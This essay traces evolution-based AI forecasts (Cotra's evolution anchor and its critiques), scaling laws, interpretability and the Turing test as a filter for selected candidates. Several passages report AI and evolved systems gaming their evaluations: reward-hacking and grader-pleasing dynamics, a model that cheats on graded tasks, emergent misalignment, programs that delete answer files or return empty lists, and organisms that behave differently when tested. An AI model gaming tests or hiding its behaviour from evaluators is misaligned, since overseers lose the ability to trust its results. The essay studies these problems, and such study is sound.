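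Language models have begun to direct the search themselves. In the spring of 2026, the roboticist Eric Jang had a model run experiments on a home-made version of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast, models at that time were good at running experiments and tuning settings but had trouble choosing the next question or abandoning a dead end.

All of evolution's recent successes depend on a model that gradient descent had already trained. Gan and Isola's random guessing similarly worked only near weights that training had found. None of this work shows that evolution could have produced the language model itself with the computing available.

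### What the machines can do, and what anyone can explain

In 1966 Fogel's evolving machines settled on predicting that no number is prime. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's model. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until the model got far ahead of him near the end. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean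 verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports Sutton's view that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence, because they learn from people instead of continually learning from their own experience. Language models have nonetheless proved the Riemann hypothesis with a mathematician's guidance.

Anyone can check that proof without knowing where it came from. Nobody can explain in detail how billions of weights produced the ideas in it, though researchers can explain some smaller things.

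For years many researchers thought that neural networks pack several unrelated concepts into the same neuron, which would make individual neurons nearly useless for explaining anything. Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire disputes this. According to a summary in *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026), Cammarata examined the language model Qwen3-32B and found that about 90% of its neurons seemed to have one main job, while only 2 to 4% looked like arbitrary mixtures. Africa treats the conclusion as a working hypothesis. Even if it holds, it provides a theory only of the parts. Similarly, biologists knew what many of the fly's neurons respond to long before they could simulate how the fly feeds.

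Researchers have also found regularities in how training changes a model. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, found that the changes made by reinforcement learning can be reduced to a single pattern in each table of weights while keeping over 99% of the improvement in reasoning. This shows where the improvement is in the weights, but doesn't explain what it consists of.

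Other work borrows its mathematics from evolutionary biology. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, treat a model's possible answers as a population. A step of training makes some answers more common and others rarer. Let $s$ measure how strongly an answer shows some trait, and let $\omega$ be the factor by which the step changes that answer's probability. The average level of the trait, $T$, then changes by

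$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s),$$

the covariance between the two. George Price derived this equation for natural selection in 1970 (his version has a second term, which is zero for traits of the answers themselves). If half the answers show a trait, and a step makes those 1.1 times as probable and the rest 0.9 times, the covariance is 0.05 and the trait rises from 50% to 55%.

A trait can therefore spread without being rewarded itself, if it tends to occur in answers that are rewarded. Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic, with a hint from the user beside each question, and rewarded only correct answers. When the hints were right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong hint in later tests. With four options, a hint that is right half the time is more accurate than guessing, so answers that agreed with the hint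 earned more reward on average. The equation tracked the change closely.

It had to, up to sampling error, because the equation holds for any change in a set of probabilities. The equation also needs the model's probabilities after the step, so it measures selection without predicting it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* goes further by making forecasts. Its equation implies that the average reward rises at a rate proportional to the spread of rewards among a model's answers to the same question. When all the answers score the same, learning stops, as it does in any search that finds only failures. After fitting one constant on a single run, the developers predicted the gains in 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79. The predictions therefore account for about 60% of the variation, which is good for such a simple formula.

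Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, appeared on 3 December 2026. It asks which training pressures make a trait, such as trying to please the grader, more common, and introduces a framework for measuring those pressures. The paper describes current discussion of these questions as mostly qualitative. Because the researchers work at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, that description is a fair indication of how young the theory is.

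Experiments keep producing results that nobody predicted. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026) describes two that seem to conflict. In 2025 Owain Evans and colleagues trained a well-behaved model to write insecure code, and it became malicious in general, recommending theft and naming Hitler as its favourite historical figure. In August 2026 Anthropic trained a model on the tasks that most encouraged cheating. It cheated constantly on anything that looked like a graded task, but otherwise behaved as well as the ordinary version. With a theory of how training shapes a model, researchers should be able to predict which of these will happen.

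*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, July 2026) lists questions that people who supervise a model would like answered, such as whether it has a goal it would deny having, and whether its written reasoning leads to its answer or only justifies one it had already reached. Steinhardt proposes training another model to answer them. If that works, people may get reliable answers about one network from another without understanding either.

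### What theory contributed

The builders still relied on theory. Backpropagation is an application of the chain rule of calculus, which dates from the 17th century. Seppo Linnainmaa described the general method in 1970, and David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized it for neural networks in 1986. By the estimate above, training that takes days with backpropagation would take millions of years without it, so no amount of money could have replaced it.

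Statistical learning theory instead tried to explain why a rule that fits past examples should work on new ones. In 1971 Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis showed how many examples are enough, provided the set of possible rules is not too rich. Large networks do not meet that condition. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard networks on 50,000 images with random labels, and the networks learned every label. The theory gives no useful guarantee for a set of rules that can fit any labels, so it could not explain why the same networks did well on new images when trained with real labels.

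Scaling laws came from measurement. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and fitted a formula to their errors:

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{411}{D^{0.28}}$$

$N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of tokens in the training text, and $L$ is the average error per token. The first term is the error that would remain however large the model. DeepMind's largest model had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, for which the formula gives an error of 1.99. About the same amount of computing could train a model with 70 billion weights on 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives 1.94. Hoffmann and colleagues built the smaller model, and it did better than the larger one on most tests.

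This resembles what John Smeaton did for the steam engine. Engineers could use the formula to decide how to allocate their computing, which made very large investments less risky. The formula does not explain why error falls in this way. It also predicts only the average error, so no one in 2022 could have used it to work out how low the error had to be for a network to prove a theorem.

### Which came first

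This history can be read as capability coming before theory. A machine has proved the Riemann hypothesis with a mathematician's guidance, although nobody has a theory of intelligence good enough to design such a machine. In *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, which asks whether chatbots are intelligent, Pothos and Widdows (2025) wrote that "our understanding of intelligence is itself incomplete". The theory-first researchers of the 2000s had expected that gap to stop, or at least greatly slow, anyone who tried to build a mind.

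On the other reading, the machines came from partial theories that accumulated over a long time. They drew on calculus, probability, information theory, statistics, measured scaling laws and many small discoveries about which designs train well. Someone with the computers of 2026 and the ideas of 1948 would have made no progress. A defender of theory can add that the field moved fastest when people understood some part of the process better, as they did after 1986 and 2022.

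Both readings fit the facts because they are about different theories. People understood a good deal about how to search but very little about what the search would find. Christiano guessed in 2014 that a clean theory of selection might make simulated evolution practical without anyone understanding minds. Something like that happened with gradient descent, although its theory is still far from clean. The brute-force proposal correctly predicted that a working system would arrive before a theory of intelligence, but it was wrong about the method, since computing power alone would not have produced that system.

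The second reading would be stronger if the partial theories had let anyone predict the result. A builder with a theory of intelligence could say, before training, which designs would be able to do research mathematics. No one could do this in 2020, and developers still find out what a new model can do mainly by testing it.

The networks also provide evidence about what we could learn from a simulated brain. Anyone with a network's weights has nearly everything that neuroscientists lack for the fly. They know the exact strength of every connection and the rule each neuron follows, and they can record all the activity at once, repeat a run exactly, and silence any neuron. Researchers have had this access to image-recognition networks since 2012 without arriving at a theory of intelligence. An emulated human brain would allow the same access and might be just as hard to explain.

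## 2020 to 2026: evolution as an upper bound in AI forecasts

By 2020 nobody with a large computing budget was planning to repeat evolution, but forecasters were using the idea to set an upper bound on the computation needed for human-level AI. If simulating evolution would produce human-level intelligence, then the computation it requires, however enormous, is an upper bound, because people would switch to any method they found that needed less. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), one of the most influential AI forecasts of the early 2020s, included this upper bound.

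Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimated when someone could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), software that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She first estimated how much computation the training would take with the methods of 2020, and then how quickly cheaper chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms would make the training affordable.

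Nobody had trained such a system, so Cotra used six biological reference points, or anchors. The lowest was the computation a human brain does from birth to age 32, about $10^{24}$ FLOP. She multiplied it by roughly a thousand, partly because neural networks need far more data than a child does. The four middle anchors combined the size of the human brain or genome with trends in machine learning, with medians from $10^{31}$ to $10^{38}$ FLOP. The highest was the evolution anchor, the computation done by all nervous systems since the first animals with neurons.

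### A billion years of worms

Cotra multiplied three numbers. The first is a population of $10^{21}$ animals alive at any time, based on estimates of $10^{20}$ to $10^{22}$ for nematode worms. The second is $10^4$ FLOPS for each animal, since the worm *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses. The third is the time since animals split from other complex life, around 600 million years, which she rounded to $10^{16}$ seconds:

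$$10^{21} \text{ animals} \times 10^{4} \text{ FLOPS} \times 10^{16} \text{ seconds} = 10^{41} \text{ FLOP}$$

These inputs give $10^{41}$, although some later accounts report a different total. The $10^{41}$ figure is close to the low end of the corrected 2012 estimate, about $3 \times 10^{41}$ FLOP for a one-year simulation.

Cotra used worms because they outnumber everything else with a brain. Seven billion people at $10^{15}$ FLOPS each add up to $7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOPS, slightly less than the worms' $10^{25}$, and people did not exist for almost all of the period. Leaving out insects matters more. A worm with 302 neurons and $10^4$ FLOPS uses about 33 FLOPS per neuron. At that rate, the $10^{24}$ insect neurons in Shulman and Bostrom's count would do three times as much computing as the worms. Including them would raise the total to about $4 \times 10^{41}$, a small change compared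 with Cotra's uncertainty of several orders of magnitude.

The anchor also fits the formula given earlier for the computation a search requires. *C. elegans* takes about three and a half days to grow up and reproduce in a laboratory. If all the worms did the same, $10^{16}$ seconds would allow about $3 \times 10^{10}$ generations and $3 \times 10^{31}$ worms, which is within Baum's range for the number of creatures that have ever lived. Each life would take only about $3 \times 10^9$ FLOP, so the total is large almost entirely because of the number of trials.

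### Why Cotra thought it was high

Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of 10%. She put 80% on the five anchors that required less computation, and the remaining 10% on the possibility that even $10^{41}$ FLOP would not be enough with 2020 methods. She could see how someone might defend 25% for that possibility, but not 50%.

Her main evidence was that machine learning had already achieved a lot with very little computation. AlphaStar, a program that played the strategy game StarCraft II, took about $10^{23}$ FLOP to train. The nervous systems in her estimate together perform that much computation in a hundredth of a second. If training were only as efficient as evolution, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the first tiny jellyfish-like animals.

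She also saw ways to improve on nature. The number of worms depends on the food supply, and nothing adjusts it to limit the computation the search needs. Survival is a noisy test because a well-designed animal often dies by accident, and an experimenter could more directly measure the abilities that matter.

Despite these reasons to lower her estimate, Cotra kept it centred on $10^{41}$, partly because she thought she might have undercounted elsewhere, for instance by ignoring evolution before neurons. The "upper bound" is therefore a soft one, a rough middle estimate of the computation evolution performed, which she had reasons to think was more than engineers would need.

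### The world around the neurons

Shulman and Bostrom had warned that counting neurons leaves out the bodies and surroundings that a programmer would also have to simulate. Sempere used this point to object to the evolutionary upper bound in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*. Computing when a neuron fires requires computing what the animal senses, just as a program that learns Go needs a board as well as a player. Sempere thought the missing computation might add many orders of magnitude but gave no definite figure.

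In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt estimate the compute for two of his examples. A computer that can run Minecraft would do about $5 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP in $10^{16}$ seconds, and one that could simulate the atmosphere would do about $4 \times 10^{29}$ in the same time. Both are less than a hundred-billionth of $10^{41}$. But one copy of Minecraft could not hold $10^{21}$ worms, so these figures show only that simulating a single shared world can take little compute.

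A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of Sempere's post considered simulating the environment of a whole planet. The commenter supposed that the simulation would use an extra $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOPS for the environment, which is 40% of what it uses for neurons and hardly matters at this scale. The Earth's surface is about $5 \times 10^{14}$ square metres, so each 10-metre by 10-metre square would get nearly $10^{12}$ FLOPS, roughly the computing speed of a good graphics card.

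That amount of computation seems generous for large animals, but Cotra's population works out to two million worms per square metre, which leaves each worm about 4,000 FLOPS for everything it touches and smells. The commenter calculated that if every worm needed its own graphics card, the total computation would rise by about seven orders of magnitude, to $10^{48}$ FLOP. The true correction depends on how much detail evolution needs, which nobody knows.

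Cotra had assumed that running the brains would take more computation than running their surroundings. Supplying text takes almost none, and programs that learned video games used about as much computation as the games did. This is a good reply for trained networks, but a weaker one for an anchor based on what happened in nature. That anchor was attractive because it described something that had actually worked, and every simplification weakens that claim. Another commenter suggested that simulated evolution might use simple games for an enormously long time. It might, but the estimate would then depend on a guess about which games are rich enough. Ahuja and Schmidt gave up trying to define a minimal world for this reason.

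Time is a further difficulty, because each generation has to finish before the next can start. To fit 600 million years into ten years, a simulation must run 60 million times faster than life. A signal between neurons takes about a millisecond, so the computer would have about 17 picoseconds to simulate each one. Light travels only five millimetres in that time. A worm's brain fits on a single chip, but a brain spread over many chips could not run that fast, and adding more chips would not help.

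### Counting atoms and counting sunlight

In *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, a blogger called meanderingmoose went further and argued that a true upper bound has to include everything, down to the molecules. Natural selection changes DNA and acts on the whole animal, so from this point of view a neuron has no special status compared with a heart or a gut. Counting the brain's computation makes sense for a child's learning, because changes in the brain make the child more capable.

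The post allows $10^{28}$ atoms for each of $10^{10}$ people, multiplies by a million for other life and the environment, and charges one operation per atom per second:

$$10^{28} \times 10^{10} \times 10^{6} \times 10^{16} = 10^{60} \text{ FLOP}$$

(The post gives $10^{70}$, which doesn't follow from its inputs.) Even $10^{60}$ is far too low for a real molecular simulation. Such simulations normally advance in steps of about $10^{-15}$ seconds, so each atom would need at least $10^{15}$ operations per second, raising the total to $10^{75}$.

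The premise is right, but it doesn't imply that anyone has to simulate atoms. A heart matters to selection through what it lets the animal do, and a short formula may describe that well enough. The post reached the modest conclusion that the date should be treated as more uncertain. It also argued that there was little reason to expect builders to reach the bound, since they have working brains to learn from.

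In *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Ege Erdil used the energy that computing requires to set an upper bound on all the computation on Earth, without simulating any of it. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at temperature $T$ takes at least $kT \ln 2$ joules, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. The Earth absorbs about $4 \times 10^{24}$ joules of sunlight a year and radiates them back into space. At 3 degrees above absolute zero, roughly the temperature of space, that energy would be enough for $10^{47}$ erasures a year.

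Ahuja and Schmidt list the reductions Erdil then made:

- two to three orders of magnitude because each FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 erasures
- four to five because real systems are much less efficient than Landauer's limit
- two to three because evolution uses only a small part of the sunlight
- two because the Earth's surface is at about 300 degrees, not 3

Together these total 10 to 13 orders of magnitude. Erdil's figure of $10^{36}$ FLOP a year is near the high end of what remains, and over a billion years it gives $10^{45}$ FLOP.

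Ahuja and Schmidt replaced Landauer's limit with the efficiency of the human brain or whole body, and got upper bounds of $6 \times 10^{40}$ and $2 \times 10^{40}$ FLOP, slightly below Cotra's figure. Their result requires that very little of the energy in sunlight reached nervous systems. A brain that does $10^{15}$ FLOPS on 20 watts gets $5 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP from each joule, so a billion years of sunlight used entirely to run such brains would support $2 \times 10^{47}$ FLOP. But plants and algae store only about a thousandth of that energy. If animals got a tenth of what they store and used a hundredth of their share to run neurons, the total would be $2 \times 10^{41}$ FLOP, which is close to the worm count.

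The energy argument therefore supports Cotra's estimate of how much computation nervous systems did, but it does not answer Sempere's objection. Simulating a process often takes much more energy than the process itself, so a computer simulating evolution may need more energy than evolution used on Earth.

### How much luck to allow for

All these figures describe one planet, on which evolution succeeded in producing intelligence. If evolution fails on most planets, a simulation with the same compute budget would probably fail too, and the observation selection effect described earlier prevents us from noticing how often evolution fails. Erdil worried that this made the upper bound useless, because the budget should be multiplied by an unknown and possibly huge number.

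The discussion under his post produced a way to limit the damage. Because the chance of completing $n$ hard steps grows as the $n$th power of the time available, a longer run helps much more than extra planets do. One estimate from Robin Hanson's work on alien civilisations implies that about one planet in $10^{20}$ produces a civilisation that spreads through space. To turn a chance of one in $10^{20}$ into a good chance, the simulation must run longer by a factor of

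$$10^{20/n}.$$

With ten hard steps, the correction is only a factor of 100. With six, Hanson's middle estimate, it is about 2,000. Erdil concluded that the correction is probably no more than six orders of magnitude, which corresponds to between three and four hard steps. It could also be zero orders of magnitude, if everything important about human intelligence appeared in the last 10 million years, which is probably too short a time to contain a hard step.

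The limit of six orders of magnitude depends heavily on the figure of $10^{20}$ planets. If intelligence arose on only one planet in $10^{1000}$, seven hard steps would add 143 orders of magnitude instead of three. Hanson's figure comes from a model of when and where civilisations appear, not from observations of them.

### A space that nobody can write down

The objections so far imply that the search would need more computation. Jennifer Lin, in a review of Cotra's report that Ahuja and Schmidt summarise, raised the possibility that it would fail with any amount of computation, because the space of candidates might contain nothing intelligent. She argued that evolution searched a larger space than the designs of 2020 covered, "in a way that we don't even know how to specify". Brains have tangled connections in both directions, their neurons follow more complicated rules, and their wiring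 changes during life.

No amount of computing will make up for a simplified search space that leaves out something essential. Designers could include everything they can think of to avoid this, but the space may then become too large to search.

Cotra described a related problem with her genome anchor. Evolution searched through genomes rather than directly through all possible brains, and a human genome holds only about 750 megabytes. To search the same compact space, researchers would have to understand how a genome builds a brain, or invent another scheme that works as well. Cotra doubted that they could do either quickly.

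Lin's doubt is now a much weaker objection to the forecast. She thought transformative AI might need a method more efficient than deep learning, and that the necessary breakthroughs could take far more than thirty years. Four years later, networks trained by gradient descent were doing research mathematics, so the space of such networks contains very capable candidates. But nobody has specified a space of simulated genomes known to contain such a candidate. This seems the most serious objection to the brute-force proposal itself, because a bigger computer would not solve the problem.

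### True but irrelevant

Other critics thought the ceiling might be correct but should have little influence on a forecast. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Marius Hobbhahn cut the weight of the evolution anchor from 10% to 3%. He argued that gradient descent is much more efficient than evolutionary search, and that people can skip large parts of evolution by building their own knowledge into a system. This change and several larger ones, such as assuming faster progress in algorithms, moved the median date for affordable transformative AI from about 2052 to about 2036. By December 2023, he thought 2030 or earlier was more likely.

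A commenter under Erdil's post made this point more harshly, arguing that a theory that puts the compute needed for intelligence near evolution's total deserves almost no weight, because it fails to explain why deep learning has achieved so much with so little. Erdil replied that an upper bound is not a prediction. That is a fair answer, but it implies that the anchor doesn't show how far below the bound the real requirement lies.

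Yudkowsky rejected all six anchors. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he argued that AI would not use computation the way evolution or a brain does, so their totals carry no useful information about AI. He expected progress to come from new methods that nobody could picture in advance. Ahuja and Schmidt quote the blogger Scott Alexander, who compared such forecasts to a Victorian scientist trying to predict spaceships by extrapolating the size of ships, when what matters is the invention of the rocket. Carl Shulman and others replied that better methods tend to follow soon after more computing becomes available, because researchers can then find out what works at the new scale. On that view, the amount of computing is a reasonable guide even when the methods change.

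### What happened to the forecast

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (2026) compares Cotra's assumptions with measurements that John Crox collected in 2025, mostly from the research group Epoch AI. Cotra had expected effective compute, the amount of computation multiplied by the gain from more efficient algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year. It actually grew about 10.7-fold a year, because physical computing grew 3.6-fold (coincidentally the same figure) and algorithms became 3 times as efficient. Over six years, the difference between actual and expected growth compounds to a factor of almost 700.

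About three quarters of the yearly shortfall, measured in orders of magnitude, came from algorithms, which Cotra had assumed would improve by about 30% a year when the real figure was about 200%. Her main evidence was a study of image recognition by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, the network Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton built in 2012, had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate than this because she thought progress on one well-defined task would be faster than progress towards transformative AI. Later research found that methods for the most advanced models were improving much faster than methods for matching AlexNet, which had become an easy task with few improvements left to find. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of her model.

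The rest of the small shortfall came from physical computing, partly because companies trained their models for longer, which she had not included. With the measured growth rates, a later version of her model puts human-level AI at about 2030, instead of in the 2050s as she originally forecast.

The anchors mattered much less. According to the review, the forecast hardly changes if one keeps only the middle anchor, a network of roughly brain size that learns tasks lasting hours to days, because the very high and very low anchors roughly cancel out. The long argument over whether evolution took $10^{41}$ or $10^{45}$ FLOP therefore barely affected the forecast. Yudkowsky expected a completely new method, which had not appeared by 2026, but he was right that a forecast of the 2050s was too late.

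### How far away the ceiling is

Suppose the largest training run so far used $10^{27}$ FLOP. That equals 100 seconds of activity by Cotra's worms, and leaves a gap of 14 orders of magnitude to the evolution anchor. If physical computing keeps growing 3.6-fold a year, closing the gap takes

$$\frac{14}{\log_{10} 3.6} \approx 25 \text{ years.}$$

The same calculation for the other estimates gives:

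| What the estimate includes | FLOP | Orders of magnitude above $10^{27}$ | Years at 3.6-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons only | $10^{41}$ | 14 | 25 |
| All computation that sunlight could have powered | $10^{45}$ | 18 | 32 |
| Neurons, with the largest allowance for luck | $10^{47}$ | 20 | 36 |
| Neurons, with a graphics card for every worm | $10^{48}$ | 21 | 38 |
| Every atom, at one operation per second | $10^{60}$ | 33 | 59 |

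These dates are not forecasts, because the growth rate cannot last that long without enormous improvements in hardware. Much of the recent growth came from companies spending more and training for longer. If spending and training time stopped growing, and the price of computation halved every two and a half years as Cotra assumed, closing the gap of 14 orders of magnitude would take 116 years.

Energy is just as serious a limit. An AI chip of the mid-2020s performs roughly $10^{12}$ FLOP per joule, so $10^{41}$ FLOP would take $10^{29}$ joules, about as much energy as the Earth absorbs from sunlight in 25,000 years. To run the simulation in a year on 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs in that time, chips would have to become millions of times more efficient.

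The higher growth rate of 10.7, which would bring $10^{41}$ within reach in about 14 years, does not apply here because it includes the threefold yearly gain in algorithms. That gain is a reduction in the computation needed to train a neural network to a given standard, and it comes from things like better network designs, training data and ways of adjusting the weights. A simulated worm that lives, breeds and dies uses none of these. As one commenter on Sempere's post noted, a better language model also does not reduce the computation needed to simulate how water flows around the worm.

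Faster chips help both kinds of work, and lower-precision arithmetic might too. Simulated evolution could also improve in its own ways, through smaller populations, cleaner tests or mutations proposed by a language model, as in AlphaEvolve. Cotra allowed for up to five orders of magnitude of improvement on the evolution anchor over time.

### What a forecaster can do with an upper bound

*“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, defends Cotra's method as a way to set limits on a forecast rather than to pick a date. For that purpose, the exact upper bound matters little. Suppose a forecaster thinks the real requirement is between $10^{27}$ and $10^{41}$ FLOP, with every order of magnitude equally likely. The chance that three more orders of magnitude are enough is then 3 in 14, or 21%. Raising the upper bound to $10^{60}$ lowers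 that chance to 9%, a noticeable drop but a small one for a bound raised by a factor of $10^{19}$. Trained networks, which do benefit from better algorithms, would gain three orders of magnitude of effective compute in about three years.

The size of the upper bound matters more to someone who uses evolution as the main reason to expect AI this century. Sempere had found that argument persuasive because it doesn't require faith in current methods. For such a person, six extra orders of magnitude mean a delay of 11 years if physical computing keeps growing 3.6-fold a year, and 50 years if only the price of computation improves. Several of the commenters who thought Sempere's objection unimportant had never put much weight on reaching the upper bound.

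An upper bound also doesn't show how far below it the easiest method lies. In 2020 Cotra's lowest and highest anchors were 14 orders of magnitude apart, even after she had adjusted the lowest upwards, and the evolution estimate was no reason to prefer one end of that range to the other. The evidence that the answer was well below $10^{41}$ came from training networks and seeing what they could do.

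The figure of $10^{41}$ is an upper bound only for a search that has a suitable search space, a rich enough simulated world and a reliable test for candidates. Natural selection needed no separate test because its candidates simply lived or died. A programmer who applied the same selection to $10^{31}$ simulated worms and their descendants would get animals that were good at surviving, but would still have to find out whether any of them was intelligent.

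## 1950 to 2026: what passing a test shows about a selected candidate

Someone searching for machine intelligence without a theory of intelligence still needs a way to recognise it, and Turing's imitation game is the best-known way to try. In his first version, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to identify the woman, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. In the usual modern version, the interrogator talks to one person and one machine and must identify the person.

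The interrogator can ask about anything and doesn't need to know how either player produces its answers, so the game could serve as the test in a brute-force search. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* explains that Turing claimed only that success would be good evidence of intelligence. An intelligent machine might fail, for example because it refuses to lie about being a machine. Rejecting it would only make the search longer. An unintelligent machine that passes is a bigger problem, because the search may stop there.

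Turing also predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who are you?* that these figures are part of his prediction, not of the test, though people often treat them as the pass mark.

Anyone who selects candidates with the game therefore has to play it many times with each one. In recent experiments, interrogators took ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, for the human in 23% of games. If passing means winning at least half the games, it takes about 70 games to bring ELIZA's chance of passing below one in a million. At five minutes a game, testing $10^{12}$ candidates this way would occupy everyone on Earth, as interrogators or human players, around the clock for about two months.

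### A machine that looks up its answers

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass the Turing test without thinking. McDermott (2013) examines it in detail in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*. The machine stores every possible one-hour conversation in which the second speaker sounds like a sensible person. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the interrogator replies, the machine repeats the process with the conversations that begin with everything typed so far, until the hour is up.

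Block concluded that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. If he was right, no test of behaviour alone can prove that a candidate is intelligent.

The table would be impossibly large. McDermott lets the interrogator type up to 500 characters at a time. With 100 symbols on the keyboard, there are about $10^{1000}$ possible opening messages, and the machine needs a sensible answer even to the nonsensical ones. There are $10^{80}$ possible messages of 40 characters, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot replied to Block that Turing needed to claim only that anything that passes in the actual world thinks, and that the table is too large to exist there.

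McDermott didn't see why that restriction should matter, and gave a different reply. If scientists ever had a working computer model of a mind, a program could in principle convert the model into an equivalent table. The table would be a faster version of the model. He argued that anyone willing to say the model has mental states should say the same of the table.

The first reply is enough for someone running a search, because the connections of a simulated human brain fit into 800 terabytes and no candidate of that size could contain Block's table. But a size limit doesn't exclude smaller programs that combine stored answers with evasions and a few good tricks. McDermott noticed that many people wrongly take Block's argument to show that such tricks are always available. How common they are depends on the space of candidates.

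### One genuine success among a million

Suppose that one candidate in $10^{12}$ is generally intelligent and always passes the test. Suppose also that one in a million of the rest passes by other means, such as luck, a memorised trick or a fault in the scoring. The test is then extremely good, since it rejects 99.9999% of the unintelligent candidates. But a blind search through $10^{12}$ candidates would find one genuine success and about a million false ones. The share of genuine candidates among those that pass is

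$$\frac{10^{-12}}{10^{-12} + 10^{-6}} \approx 10^{-6}.$$

Doctors face the same problem when they screen apparently healthy people for a very rare disease. Even if the test is accurate, most positive results are false, because so few people have the disease that false positives outnumber real cases.

More tests can solve this. If the false candidates pass a second test at the same rate, and passing the first makes them no more likely to pass the second, about one of the million remains alongside the genuine candidate. After a third such test, the chance that any false one remains is about one in a million. For $k$ tests, the odds that a candidate that has passed them all is genuine are

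$$10^{-12} \times 10^{6k} \text{ to } 1.$$

All of this depends on the tests being independent. Holding the same kind of conversation three times removes candidates that were lucky, but keeps those with a trick that works in every conversation. If 1,000 of the million false candidates have such a trick, a candidate that passes has at most a 1 in 1,001 chance of being the genuine one, no matter how many conversations follow. The next test has to be of a different kind, such as learning an unfamiliar game or repairing a machine.

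### Why guided search makes it worse

In a blind search, false candidates turn up only as often as they occur in the search space. A guided search follows any change that raises the score, so it tends to find whichever way of passing is easiest to reach. If a trick takes ten small improvements and general intelligence takes ten thousand, the search will nearly always reach the trick first. It may then stop improving, because the trick already gets the maximum score.

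Doing well at the imitation game would show less about a program that a search selected for winning it than about one that somebody built to control traffic. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop working once people use it as a target. Similarly, a driver who does well on an unfamiliar road has shown more than one who has spent a year practising the test route.

Extra tests also lose much of their value if the search uses their scores, because it then optimises for passing all of them. The searcher can keep one test hidden until the end, but this protection weakens with repeated use. If a team repeats the search until a candidate passes, the hidden test becomes part of the selection. Suppose one run in a thousand ends with a genuine candidate, and 1% of the false ones would pass the hidden test. The team will get a pass after about 90 runs on average, and the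 chance that this candidate is genuine is only about 9%.

Going back to blind search isn't practical, because raising and testing $10^{12}$ of the hypothetical twenty-year brains described earlier would take about $6 \times 10^{34}$ FLOP.

### Programs that met the letter of their test

People who run evolutionary searches often see this. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, collected 32 first-hand stories from them, including Sims's account of the tall creatures that fell over.

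Several stories concern GenProg, which evolves repairs for faulty programs and scores each version by how many tests it passes. Researchers applied it to a program that sometimes sorted numbers incorrectly, and their tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. The winning version always returned an empty list, in which nothing is out of order. In another experiment, the scoring procedure compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One evolved program deleted the files, after which every program in the population received a perfect score.

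Another group evolved networks that were supposed to learn which objects were food and which were poison. Some of the best networks ignored nearly all the information about the objects. The researchers had always alternated food and poison, so a network could score well by eating every second object.

Charles Ofria studied digital organisms that copy themselves, and he wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. After each mutation, his system measured the mutant's speed in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Speeds rose anyway, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them. Ofria then varied the inputs to match the normal environment. Some organisms only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying, so a fraction of them passed the test and copied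 faster afterwards. He solved the problem by tracking speeds in the normal environment from one generation to the next.

Ofria's organisms were far too simple to understand that they were being tested. Selection alone made them behave differently during the test, because deleting the organisms that showed their speed in it left only those that did not show it.

Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from about 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, so the stories can't show how often tests fail. They think the most common surprise in the field is probably a mismatch between what researchers meant to select and what they selected. Tests may fail more often than anyone knows, because researchers might not notice a false candidate that behaves plausibly. They noticed the empty list and the deleted files because the results were absurd.

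### Language models pass the imitation game

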